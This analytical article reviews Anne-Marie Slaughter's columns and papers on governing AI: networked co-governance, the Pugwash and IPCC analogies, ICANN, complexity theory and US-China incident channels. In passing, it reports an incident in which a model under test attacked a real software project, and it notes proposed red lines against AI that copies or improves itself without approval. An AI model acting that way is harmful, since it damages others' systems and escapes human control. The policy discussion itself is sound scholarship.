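# Anne-Marie Slaughter's op-eds and columns on governing artificial intelligence

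## Slaughter's career, her theory of networks and her first columns on digital governance

Anne-Marie Slaughter is an American international lawyer and foreign-policy writer who has argued since 2019 that no single government or international institution can govern digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). She proposes linked networks in which governments, companies and civic groups draft rules together. Slaughter had already spent two decades describing how bank supervisors, judges and other officials cooperate across borders. Her AI pieces apply the same model to a new subject, and whether her proposals hold up depends a good deal on how well it fits.

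According to Slaughter's curriculum vitae, she taught law at the University of Chicago and then at Harvard between 1990 and 2002, and was dean of Princeton's school of public and international affairs until 2009. She then spent two years as director of the US State Department's policy planning office, which does the department's long-range thinking. According to Princeton University's *Biography*, she was the first woman in that post. She led New America, a Washington think tank, from September 2013 to June 2026 and is now a senior adviser there. She is also a contributing editor of the Financial Times and a columnist for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion pieces to newspapers around the world. Project Syndicate's *Anne-Marie Slaughter* page listed 110 commentaries between 2006 and January 2025.

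Few of those concern AI. Slaughter's list of publications up to January 2025 yields seven pieces that deal with AI or lead directly to it:

| Date | Title | Co-authors | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2019 | What Will Really Determine the Winner … Over A.I.? | none | Slate (Future Tense) |
| 25 March 2019 | How to Govern a Digitally Networked World | Fadi Chehadé | Project Syndicate |
| 24 July 2023 | AI's Pugwash Moment | Fadi Chehadé | Project Syndicate |
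| 24 July 2023 | The Rise of AI Forces Us to Reinterpret Our Human Intelligence | none | Financial Times |
| 29 April 2024 | Complexity and the Global Governance of AI | Gordon LaForge, Simon Levin and others | New America |
| 27 May 2024 | Can AI Improve Family Life? | Avni Patel Thompson | Project Syndicate |
| 24 September 2024 | Say More (interview) | none | Project Syndicate |

Slaughter argues for network governance mostly in the two columns she wrote with Chehadé and the 2024 paper she wrote with LaForge, so it is hard to tell which parts of the design are hers.

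Her more recent columns cover other subjects. Her April and June 2025 columns in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Stories by Anne-Marie Slaughter for Project Syndicate* open with Donald Trump's disregard for checks and balances and with the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. An October 2025 column in Addis Fortune begins with Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly. *Building a middle power world order* (Slaughter, 2026) starts from Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney's argument at Davos that middle-sized countries can build a new order themselves.

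### Networks before AI

In *A New World Order* (2004), Slaughter argued that parts of a state deal directly with their counterparts abroad, while the state also acts as a single unit through its president and foreign ministry. Financial regulators work with foreign regulators, and judges read and cite foreign judges. The standard example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The committee has no legal power over any bank, but it shapes how banks behave in dozens of countries because supervisors apply its standards under national law.

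Slaughter saw early that government networks raise an accountability problem, since officials who settle matters among themselves may escape oversight by their own parliaments. She published an article titled "Agencies on the Loose?" in 2000 and another on the accountability of government networks in 2001.

The networks in the 2004 book consist of officials, while those in *The Chessboard and the Web* (Slaughter, 2017) also include companies, civic groups, cities and criminals. The title contrasts two ways of looking at the world. In the chessboard view, states make moves and anticipate their rivals' replies, and the world looks like a classroom map with borders and capitals. In the web view, it looks more like a photograph of the earth at night, where lights show where people live, trade and travel, regardless of borders. States still exercise power, and Slaughter grants that the chessboard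 view is accurate much of the time.

Slaughter thinks a body of strategy for the web is missing. Thomas Schelling, the economist who applied game theory to the Cold War, gave governments a way to recognise which bargaining game they were playing and to choose moves accordingly. Slaughter wants network theory to help in the same way with problems that arise because people or systems have too many connections, too few, or the wrong kind. The structure of the network matters a great deal in these problems. A shortage of electricity caused the Indian blackout of 2012, but it spread to 670 million people because the grid depended on a few central stations. Slaughter complains that officials mostly respond to networked problems by calling a meeting, and that they put enormous effort into the conference but far less into choosing who attends and keeping those people connected for a specific task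 afterwards.

Her opening example is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2015. The United States urged its allies to stay out, but Britain joined, and Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea followed. Commentators saw this as a defeat for Washington. Slaughter argues that Washington should have encouraged its allies to join, because it would then have learned more about the bank and could have shaped the bank's rules through them. She assumes that a government at the centre of many relationships can steer an institution it does not control, and the coordinating hub in her later proposals relies on the same assumption.

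The book's reasons for networks differ from those Slaughter would later need for AI. In the introduction, she goes below the level of the state largely because many governments are corrupt, incompetent or barely functioning, and because even good ones are often too far from the problem. Big-city governments, for instance, share information with one another after terrorist attacks. Neither reason fits the American or Chinese government and its own technology companies especially well, because those governments are strong and the companies are close at hand. The case for governing AI through networks therefore needs a different reason, and in 2019 she offered speed.

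### The Slate piece on China and the United States

Slaughter's first piece with AI in its title had little to do with governing it. New America's reprint of *What Will Really Determine the Winner … Over A.I.?* (2019) begins with a disagreement among foreign-policy experts. Some see a patient China extending its reach while the United States retreats, and others see an ageing China heading for slower growth and social unrest. Slaughter observes that technology writers instead describe the two countries leaving everyone else behind. The futurist Amy Webb counts nine companies at the front of AI research, six American and three Chinese. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google in China, expects the next phase to reward applying AI more than inventing it, and thinks China has the advantage there.

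Slaughter then asks readers to suppose that the rivalry between the two countries matters less than a larger one between people and machines, and that the strongest country is the one whose people have the most control over their lives. She expects a "romantic rebellion" like the artistic and political one that followed the first Industrial Revolution. She again cites Lee, who concluded after a cancer diagnosis that work had crowded out what mattered, and who now wants AI to serve care and education. If control over one's life is the measure of strength, she bets on the United States because of its traditions of individualism, openness and rebellion. For the United States to win by that measure, she writes, American technology companies would have to stop designing for white and Asian men when half or more of their users are women, and the government would have to change too.

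Slaughter's evidence for this is thin, consisting of two recent books and one historical analogy. She also offers no way to measure how much control a population has over its life, so it would be difficult to show that the bet had failed. The piece does contain an early form of a claim she kept, that AI should serve human beings ahead of "private profits and public power". She is suspicious of both companies and states, but she proposes no institution to restrain either. She predicts only that repeated failures will bring liability, forced data sharing and stronger competition.

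### "How to Govern a Digitally Networked World"

Less than two weeks later, on 25 March 2019, Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé published their institutional proposal, "How to Govern a Digitally Networked World", through Project Syndicate. Chehadé had run the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses, from 2012 to 2016. He also sat on a panel that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had assembled in 2018 to propose ways to improve digital cooperation, led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a co-founder of Alibaba. The panel's report was due in June 2019, and the column seems partly intended to influence it.

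The column is about the whole technology sector and the problems that arise where the digital and physical worlds collide. It mentions AI once, as a "close cousin" of digital technology. Slaughter and Chehadé report that there was already demand for rules. At Davos that January, the leaders of Japan, South Africa, China and Germany had called for global oversight of the sector. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" against cyberattacks on citizens in peacetime, and Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, wanted an American version of the European Union's data-protection law.

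The two argue against building one institution to meet that demand. Governments designed the existing international bodies for the problems of the 19th and 20th centuries, they write, and those bodies cannot work at "internet speed". They argue that no government or group of governments can govern the digital world, though people once imagined that one institution could govern global security or the monetary system. Because the internet is a network of networks, they think its governing structures should be networks too.

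That last step is an analogy and proves little by itself. Power grids and telephone systems are also networks, and national regulators govern them from a single office. The argument about speed is stronger, because a treaty takes years to negotiate while a software company can change its product in a week. But Slaughter and Chehadé assert that networks are faster without giving an example. Companies, ministries and campaigners with conflicting interests may need a long time to agree.

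They propose instead *digital co-governance*, in which governments, companies and civic groups make rules together in networks that run themselves. It requires governments to govern alongside the private and civic sectors in a more collaborative and agile way than they are used to. Customers and users have to learn their responsibilities and assert their rights. Businesses have to answer to everyone with a stake in what they do, not only to shareholders.

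The networks produce *norms*, which here means actionable rules, with guidelines for carrying them out, that anyone may adopt voluntarily. National or international authorities may later turn a norm into law, but Slaughter and Chehadé call this top-down action a last resort and would like legislators to use the norm as the blueprint.

A *hub* coordinates the networks. It activates a network when an issue comes up and makes sure the relevant experts are in it. It also serves as an exchange, so that norms can spread from one network to others and groups do not duplicate work. The hub holds the whole system to principles that include openness and subsidiarity, meaning that decisions stay at the lowest level able to handle them. In time it might help governments and businesses adopt norms. It cannot command its members, and its task is to distribute resources and power to them.

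### Facial-recognition data, step by step

Slaughter and Chehadé name facial-recognition data, the sharing of patients' records with insurers, and hidden advertising aimed at children as issues that a hub might take up. They do not work through an example, but their procedure is specific enough to follow. A hub might, for instance, take up a case in which shops have begun comparing the faces of everyone who walks in with a database of suspected thieves.

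The hub would convene a network of retailers, the firms that sell the software, data-protection officials, civil-liberties groups and engineers who can test how often the system picks out the wrong person. The network would draft a norm, which might require shops to post a notice at the door, delete non-matching facial data within a day, and have an employee check each match before anybody approaches a customer. The guidelines would explain how to do this with ordinary equipment. The hub would then circulate the norm, and a supermarket chain in one country and a software firm in another could adopt it in the same month, with no parliament involved. If enough companies adopted it, no law would be needed; otherwise, a legislature could make the text binding.

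Slaughter and Chehadé do not say what would trigger the move to law. They set no deadline and no level of adoption below which a norm counts as a failure, and they do not assign anyone to make that judgement. They also do not say who would check that a chain that has announced the one-day rule really deletes the data. A supplier could also move its servers to a country whose government has no interest in the norm, a problem the column does not address.

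Companies have little incentive to adopt the norm where it would matter most. Slaughter and Chehadé expect companies to cooperate because a continued lack of norms will hurt growth and erode trust, and they cite Smith and Cook. Microsoft and Apple sell to people who know their names and can buy from someone else. But the firm that supplies the face database sells to shops. The people whose faces it holds never chose it and mostly have not heard of it, so their distrust does little harm to its business. Such a firm would be the most likely to refuse, and it would have filled its database by the time a legislature noticed and acted.

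Slaughter and Chehadé have a reply of sorts. They would rather start with a "functional and proven approach" and adapt it than spend another year debating a perfect system, which is a reasonable preference in an opinion column. But the proof they offer is the record of existing "networks of national regulators", and their examples are the Basel Committee, the Financial Stability Board (which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators) and ICANN. ICANN is not a network of national regulators. The other two are made up largely of officials who hold legal power at home. When bank supervisors agree on a capital standard in Basel, they can impose it on their own banks, so the standard ordinarily takes effect through national law. In the facial-recognition network, only the data-protection officials would have anything like that power, and they would sit beside the firms they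 regulate, under a procedure that asks them not to use it until everything else has failed.

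## The case from precedent: nuclear scientists, the climate panel and the internet's institutions

In *AI's Pugwash Moment*, a Project Syndicate column of 24 July 2023, Slaughter and Chehadé kept ICANN as a model but replaced the bank supervisors from their 2019 column with nuclear and climate scientists. This time they wrote about AI itself, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

They begin by writing that AI and nuclear weapons both "pose existential risks to humanity", although they add that AI holds as much promise as peril and that its destructive capacity was "still more theoretical than real". They do not argue for the existential claim, which was common that summer. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Other experts disagreed,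 and if they were right, the comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker.

The remark about theoretical harm no longer fits the danger of a model attacking real software. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described an incident from that July in which a model under test had attacked a real software project. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

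An attack on one software project is still far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb. AI scientists would first have to agree on what the danger is, while the physicists of 1957 could start with how to stop states from using the bomb. They already knew what it did, because the United States had obliterated a Pacific island with one in 1952.

### What Pugwash did

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels traces the Pugwash movement to a 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and propose ways to reduce the nuclear threat. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The meeting grew into a permanent series of conferences, and the movement won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

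For AI, Slaughter and Chehadé want scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework. The group could start from principles that the White House, the European Union, the OECD and UNESCO had already issued. It would mostly connect the people involved, get them to agree on the necessary measures, and make sure those measures took effect widely. This is close to the coordinating hub of the 2019 column but not much like Pugwash, where physicists from both sides of the Cold War could talk privately but did not coordinate an industry or supervise how anyone carried out a rule.

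Chehadé's proposal the next year was closer to the original Pugwash conferences. In *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, Chehadé (2024) called for a conference of no more than two dozen AI scientists from all the key countries, shielded from commercial and political pressure. The scientists would write the guardrails, businesses would adopt them voluntarily, and governments would legislate only when necessary. He described this approach as proven and credited Pugwash with laying the foundations of the nuclear non-proliferation treaties.

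This account gives the scientists too much credit, or at least leaves out what governments did. Historians generally credit the conferences with technical groundwork for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and with helping to persuade Soviet officials to accept limits on missile defences in 1972. But governments negotiated those treaties and agreed to be bound by them, and the non-proliferation treaty relies on International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors who visit nuclear plants. The world's stock of warheads also grew from roughly 6,000 in 1957 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Slaughter and Chehadé concede that the world is hardly free of nuclear weapons, and Slaughter had co-written a column called "Ban Nuclear Weapons Now" 14 months earlier.

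Chehadé's example from biology has a similar gap. At Asilomar, California, in 1975, scientists agreed on guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. American universities followed the guidelines largely because the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made its own version a condition of funding. The companies that build the largest AI models do not depend on public grants.

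Governments owned the nuclear bombs, so a physicist who persuaded a government had persuaded the party that controlled the weapon. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, by contrast, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) describe the leading AI laboratories as powerful actors in their own right, able to change global security faster than states can design regulations. A scientist at an AI meeting may work for one of those laboratories. Chehadé would avoid this conflict of interest by choosing people like Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, but that would exclude many of the people who know the newest models best.

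Scientists were already holding something like the meeting he wanted. The International Dialogues on AI Safety first brought Chinese and Western researchers together in October 2023, three months after the joint column. In Beijing in March 2024, a month before Chehadé's article, participants proposed red lines, including one against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. The group that met in Venice later that year included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Gardels presents the dialogues as successors to Pugwash. They show that the private channel can work for AI, even between rivals, but their statements are not binding and no inspectorate or funding agency backs them.

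Pugwash itself has since taken up AI. Its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) describes a meeting that Pugwash helped to organise at Castel Gandolfo in July 2026, where Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and people from the AI industry discussed the risks that AI and nuclear weapons create together. This subject is narrower than AI governance in general, and Pugwash has some standing on it with the governments concerned.

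### Four aims, three designs

Slaughter and Chehadé say that institutions will be vital to governing AI. They start from "networked multilateralism", UN Secretary-General António Guterres's term for closer cooperation among the UN, other international bodies and non-state groups. They add that each network must serve a specific function.

They took their functions from a new paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, actually call the four items in question objectives. They keep the word "functions" for eight kinds of work that an institution can do, such as setting standards or inspecting compliance, and mark which kinds of work serve which objective. The column leaves out the eight kinds of work. Putting them back shows where its design is incomplete:

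| Objective | Institution in the 2023 column | Work that Ho and colleagues definitely assign to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ensuring safe development and use | Cumulation network like the IPCC, with a hierarchical body still needed to act | Build consensus on risks; set standards; support their use |
| Spreading beneficial technology | Innovation-collaboration network | Build consensus on opportunities; widen access |
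| Harmonising regulation | Multi-hub network | Set standards; support their use |
| Managing geopolitical risks | None | Monitor compliance; control inputs such as chips |

A *cumulation network* has a central hub that gathers information from many sources and assembles it into shared knowledge. Slaughter and Chehadé's examples include Wikipedia and the US cybersecurity agency's system for reporting incidents. An *innovation-collaboration network* has many scattered sources of ideas and a few hubs that turn the ideas into practice. Each hub might serve a region or one of the UN's development goals. A *multi-hub network* is looser and open to almost everyone, with several centres and no single authority. Slaughter and Chehadé choose it for regulation because they think AI is too broad and fast-moving for one regulator, or even several, to guide alone.

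They name geopolitical risk as one of four functions but do not return to it, though it is the hardest of the four to give to a voluntary network. Ho and colleagues worry that governments will regulate too little because each wants its own AI industry to win. They think states may eventually need agreements with monitoring, and perhaps controls on the chips and data that go into dangerous systems. A government that suspects a rival of cheating wants inspections, and a forum for sharing best practice will not reassure it.

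In 2023 Slaughter and Chehadé also moved away from their 2019 position that top-down law was a last resort and that no group of governments could govern the digital world. They observed that a cumulation hub cannot act quickly on what it learns, and concluded that governing AI still needs a hierarchical body through which many governments can take decisions and carry them out. Their example is "a functioning UN Security Council".

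They do not explain the change, but the nuclear comparison is probably the reason. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, a norm that most developers adopt is not enough. The two positions can be compatible if networks handle ordinary regulation and a body with real authority handles emergencies. But the column does not specify that body's membership, voting rule or powers. The word "functioning" is also a large concession, because the United States and China, home to the leading AI companies, each have a veto in the existing Council. Slaughter (2025), in *What's Next for Multilateralism?*, writes that the UN "is impotent" when the Council's five permanent members are at odds.

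### Whether a climate panel for AI could prompt action

The IPCC assesses climate research for governments. Slaughter and Chehadé call it a network of networks that is very good at accumulating knowledge. They point to a proposal for a similar body, the Global AI Observatory, which would monitor and report on AI's risks and harms. The idea for the observatory came from the Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York.

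The IPCC is a strong precedent for settling what scientists know. It published its first report in 1990, governments signed the UN climate convention two years later, and the panel's findings have framed every major climate negotiation since. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990. Governments had an agreed account of the problem for most of that time but still disagreed about who should pay to solve it.

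Science led to prompt action on the ozone layer, which makes it a useful comparison. Ho and colleagues list the panel that studies ozone depletion as another possible model for AI. It reports to the members of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty with binding limits on the chemicals that do the damage, and the members can tighten those limits when the science shows the problem is worse. It also helped that the chemicals had few producers, who could develop substitutes. Slaughter and Chehadé propose a scientific hub and a hierarchical institution that could form a similar arrangement, but they don't connect the two, and nothing in the column would oblige the institution to respond to the Observatory.

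An AI panel would also have less research to draw on. Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists wrote a recent IPCC assessment from about 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023. Governments nominate the IPCC's experts, and Ho and colleagues expect politics to influence a panel more easily when it has no established science to rely on. A full IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, longer than ChatGPT has existed. Ho and colleagues suggest that the pace of AI might call for smaller and less formal advisory panels.

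The International AI Safety Report is the work of roughly such a panel. It grew out of Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Bengio chairs the report, which makes no policy recommendations. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries have nominated advisers. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, so it has largely solved the problem of speed.

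The UN followed with a more official version in August 2025, when the General Assembly passed a resolution creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel is to have 40 members and publish a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others, with its first meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue cover only non-military uses of AI, which leaves much of the geopolitical risk off their agenda.

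Slaughter and Chehadé were therefore right about which institution governments would find easiest to build. Governments now have two scientific hubs and a forum, but they have not created a body that could order a developer to stop, which the column says is still needed.

### ICANN and the request to remove .ru

Slaughter and Chehadé take their precedent for the regulatory network from internet governance, Chehadé's old field. Several loosely connected bodies look after the internet, each with its own job. For example, the World Wide Web Consortium develops web standards, and the Internet Governance Forum hosts policy discussions. ICANN works through dozens of self-organised groups and with five regional bodies that hand out numerical internet addresses. Slaughter and Chehadé attribute the internet's stability to this arrangement and model their digital co-governance on it.

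Participants have a reason to follow ICANN's rules that AI developers lack. Two websites cannot share one address, so almost every computer on the internet relies on the same master directory, called the root zone. A company that wants to sell addresses with a new ending, such as .shop, must sign a contract with ICANN to get an entry in that directory. An AI developer can train a model in its own data centre and sell access to it, or publish it for others to copy, without an entry in any shared directory. The model will work equally well if the developer ignores every proposed norm.

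ICANN also developed with state involvement, performing its central task under a contract with the US government until 2016. Although the internet bodies have kept the system running, Ho and colleagues warn that setting standards tends to be slow, especially when many countries and kinds of participants are involved. Slaughter and Chehadé preferred networks in 2019 mainly for their speed, so this warning is a problem for their argument.

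Hardware is probably AI's closest equivalent to the internet's root zone. Ho and colleagues point out that a small number of countries host the cloud-computing industry and the supply chain for advanced chips, and that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales of certain chips and chipmaking machines to China. A rule backed by access to chips would have some force. But governments control that access and have used it against a rival, which is very different from peer-to-peer self-government.

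Slaughter and Chehadé cite a case from 2022 as evidence that internet bodies can handle political questions. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the Ukrainian authorities pressed ICANN to remove Russia's domain, .ru, from the root zone. Slaughter and Chehadé write that 12 institutions in four countries manage the zone, that ICANN coordinates but does not control them, and that the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority "declined the request". This makes the decision sound more dispersed than it was. The 12 institutions run the servers that distribute copies of the root zone, but they do not decide what goes in it. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority is a function that ICANN performs, and ICANN's chief executive sent the refusal within days. He wrote that ICANN had to stay neutral and had no power to impose sanctions.

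The episode shows that a non-governmental body can withstand a government's pressure in wartime, and the refusal probably helped to keep the internet from splitting. Had ICANN agreed, other governments would have asked for similar removals, and some might have set up rival directories. A network that governs AI, however, would sometimes have to judge a developer's behaviour and act on that judgement. The .ru case doesn't show whether a network could do this, because ICANN kept everyone's trust by declining to judge how a country behaved.

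### Who should make the rules: the columns of 2024 to 2026

In her later columns on international order, Slaughter returns to the missing institution but hardly discusses AI. In *A summit caught between past and future*, Hale and Slaughter (2024) assess the UN's Summit of the Future. They argue that a system designed to let a handful of great powers steer the world no longer fits it, and that the summit's main document begins to outline a new one. They mention AI twice, once alongside gene editing as an emerging technology, and once alongside climate change and misinformation as a field where companies, cities and other non-state groups have growing influence. They welcome the Global Digital Compact, an agreement attached to the main document, because it calls those groups "essential". They do not mention that the compact also committed governments to creating the scientific panel and global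 dialogue on AI, which turned out to be its most concrete result on AI.

They are cautiously hopeful about the Security Council, since member states had agreed to discuss limits on the veto. Slaughter is less patient a year later in *What's Next for Multilateralism?*, which does not mention AI. She suggests that eight large contributors to the UN budget convene the General Assembly outside the United States for a few years. She also imagines an order of intersecting coalitions of states and non-state groups, which she compares to an armadillo's overlapping scales.

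*Building a middle power world order*, from early 2026, goes furthest. Slaughter argues that government by consensus "does not work", because it allows for a veto, and that representative majorities should be able to decide even when a minority objects. She suggests that middle powers could act through the General Assembly and develop practices that in effect amend the UN Charter. Canada could also invite other middle powers to form an "M20", which would vote as a bloc in other institutions. She wants rules that no one can break with impunity. The column never mentions AI, and mentions digital technology only once, in a list of subjects that need rules. But unlike the 2023 column, it offers a voting rule for an institution that is meant to decide and act.

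Slaughter and Stephen Heintz, president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, continued the argument in March 2026 in *Building the Middle-Power World Order*, a column in Kritik Bakis. They advise middle powers to plan now for a crisis large enough to make a new order possible, as the Allies began planning the UN in 1941. They list "hyper-disruptive technologies" among the sources of such a crisis, and say these are advancing too fast for even their inventors to understand or control. They presumably mean AI, but do not name it. Slaughter's next column plainly about AI, *The intelligence that AI is missing*, written with Patel Thompson in June 2026, looks forward to a "care-plus economy" of teaching, counselling and other work built on human connection.

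Applying the middle-power plan to AI is therefore left to the reader, and it soon proves difficult. Slaughter expects middle powers to work around the United States where it will not follow the rules. The General Assembly did roughly that in February 2026, when it approved the members of its AI panel despite a US vote against them. A majority there could appoint 40 scientists, but it could not control what a company in California trains. Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

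The middle powers still have some leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful degree of choice. Japan and the Netherlands make machines that advanced chip factories need. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse to import AI from countries that an international body has not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries that fail aviation standards. The bloc Slaughter proposes would be a large market to lose. But for an import ban to work, the bloc's members would have to give up some of the best AI systems during the dispute, while competitors outside the bloc kept using them.

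## The case from theory and values: complex systems, company liability and democratic AI

Slaughter's columns with Chehadé rely mostly on precedent. *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, an April 2024 policy paper by LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, gives the fullest theory behind them. It treats AI and the society that uses it as a *complex adaptive system*, which has many interacting parts and changes in ways that can't be predicted from the parts alone. The global economy is one of the paper's examples.

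The paper has 18 authors, including the ecologist Simon Levin, the political scientist Robert Axelrod, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nick Silitch, who had retired from the insurer Prudential. Pylypuha (2024) writes in *How Complexity Thinking Can Help the World Navigate AI* that they belonged to a study group that New America, Princeton and Arizona State University convened with support from the Rockefeller Foundation.

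### Feedback loops and five difficulties

A *feedback loop* arises when the result of a change affects how the change continues. Positive feedback enlarges the change. For example, a company with the best AI model attracts the most customers, spends their money on more chips and trains an even better model. Negative feedback dampens a change, as a thermostat does when it shuts off the heating in a warm room. Negative feedback is usually desirable, although LaForge and colleagues warn that too strong a correction can overshoot. They want institutions to provide corrective feedback before harmful patterns become permanent, and they give five reasons why this is hard.

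AI changes faster than the law. The computation used to train AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in the three years a law might take to pass. The paper connects this to the Collingridge dilemma: a society can easily change a technology while it knows little about its harms, but by the time it knows more, it may depend on the technology too much to change it.

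Deep uncertainty makes haste risky too. Models are opaque and gain abilities unexpectedly, and nobody could reliably forecast even many near-term effects. A government that panics over a new ability may regulate it in a way that locks in a more dangerous feature. This is in tension with the complaint about slow law, because the obvious way to move faster is to act before the evidence is in. LaForge and colleagues want institutions that keep adjusting as they learn. That is sensible, but they don't discuss how companies would plan around rules that keep changing.

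Corporate concentration is the third difficulty. A handful of American and Chinese companies build the most powerful models, and the paper describes these companies as more powerful than most governments. They will help to govern AI whether or not anyone plans it. The 2019 column treated companies mainly as partners that would cooperate because they needed the public's trust, while the paper also treats them as part of the danger.

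LaForge and colleagues base their argument about inequality on a result from network science called preferential attachment, in which new connections go mostly to whoever already has the most. In the simplest version, the chance of getting the next link is proportional to the number of links one already has. If one country has 90 links and another has 10, the first gets nine of every ten new links on average. When the network doubles, the gap grows from 80 to 160, but the shares stay at 90% and 10%. This supports their prediction that the poor will fall "ever further behind" in absolute terms, but falling behind in relative terms would require a stronger mechanism.

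The last difficulty is that many harms are dispersed. When algorithms promote political content, damage such as polarisation or lost trust appears only across a whole society, and no single piece seriously harms the person who reads it.

### Public computing on CERN's scale

The authors think that computing power and training data are points where a modest intervention could change the whole system. They want governments to invest jointly in computing centres and data repositories for researchers, start-ups and smaller countries. They also want an international public research effort on the scale of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The money might come from globally coordinated wealth taxes, fees on the excess profits of very large AI companies, or tiny taxes on AI transactions.

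CERN runs on a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. A public laboratory with CERN's budget could study how large models work or build specialised ones for renewable energy, both of which LaForge and colleagues ask for. But it could not train models that compete with AI companies' best, so it would do little to reduce those companies' power.

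Public computing also conflicts with the paper's concern about AI's spread across countries and fields, which it lists among the challenges that any institution must handle. Cheap computing would speed up that spread, and the paper does not specify whom the centres should turn away.

### Which remedies need complexity theory

Most of the main remedies have an older justification that works at least as well:

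| Remedy | Reason from complexity theory | Reason that stands without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing centres | Computing power and data are high-leverage points | Newcomers cannot afford enough chips |
| Public research on CERN's scale | Too few actors may prevent corrective feedback | Companies underfund research that earns no profit |
| Hotlines between rivals | Complex systems depend on regular communication | A rival may mistake an accident for an attack |
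| Binding liability | Lawsuits act as negative feedback | Companies take more care when they pay for harm |

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 because messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis, a problem they could see without a theory of complex systems. Legal scholars have likewise defended liability as an incentive to take care since at least the 1970s.

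The paper's advice to look for leverage points and thresholds in advance depends more on the theory. Its example of a leverage point is the economic order after the Second World War. LaForge and colleagues say the architects of that order turned separate relationships between pairs of countries into a global system through the most-favoured-nation principle, which obliges a member to offer every other member the best trade terms it offers anyone. This is a good illustration, but historians can identify that leverage point because they know what happened next. LaForge and colleagues do not name a threshold for AI and leave that search to the proposed Global AI Observatory.

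They also write that a suitable response needs authority that national borders do not impede. The Observatory would lack that authority because it would only issue assessments and convene debates, although they suggest that some version of it could meet all the requirements. The 2023 column stated more plainly that a body with the power to make decisions was needed.

The authors call complexity only a "useful heuristic" and ask whether it leads to specific tools. It does help policymakers ask how a company will respond to a rule and whether one remedy will undo another. But the theory is compatible with quite different recommendations, and a reader who rejected it could still accept nearly all of the ones the authors make.

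### The American and Chinese hotline

LaForge and colleagues recommend always-active "red phones" between rival powers, along with forums where rivals feel comfortable talking. They also recommend that democracies cooperate more closely with one another.

A first attempt in May 2024, a month after the paper, did not go well. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts to the meeting in Geneva, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

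The two governments went further after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to create a channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides differ even on the name, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

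So the paper's recommendation was practical enough for two rivals to adopt something very like it. It is much less clear whether the channel will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. China's public summary did not mention testing before release. The governments had not announced a separate date for the round of talks due that month. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

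A hotline also needs someone willing to answer it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, an endorsement by two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

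The paper's own reasoning supports the process. It compares communication between powers to ants touching antennae, which ants do constantly, not only in a crisis. Regular exchanges between the people who test models in each country would be closer to this than an emergency line, and they might give both sides a shared idea of what a serious incident looks like.

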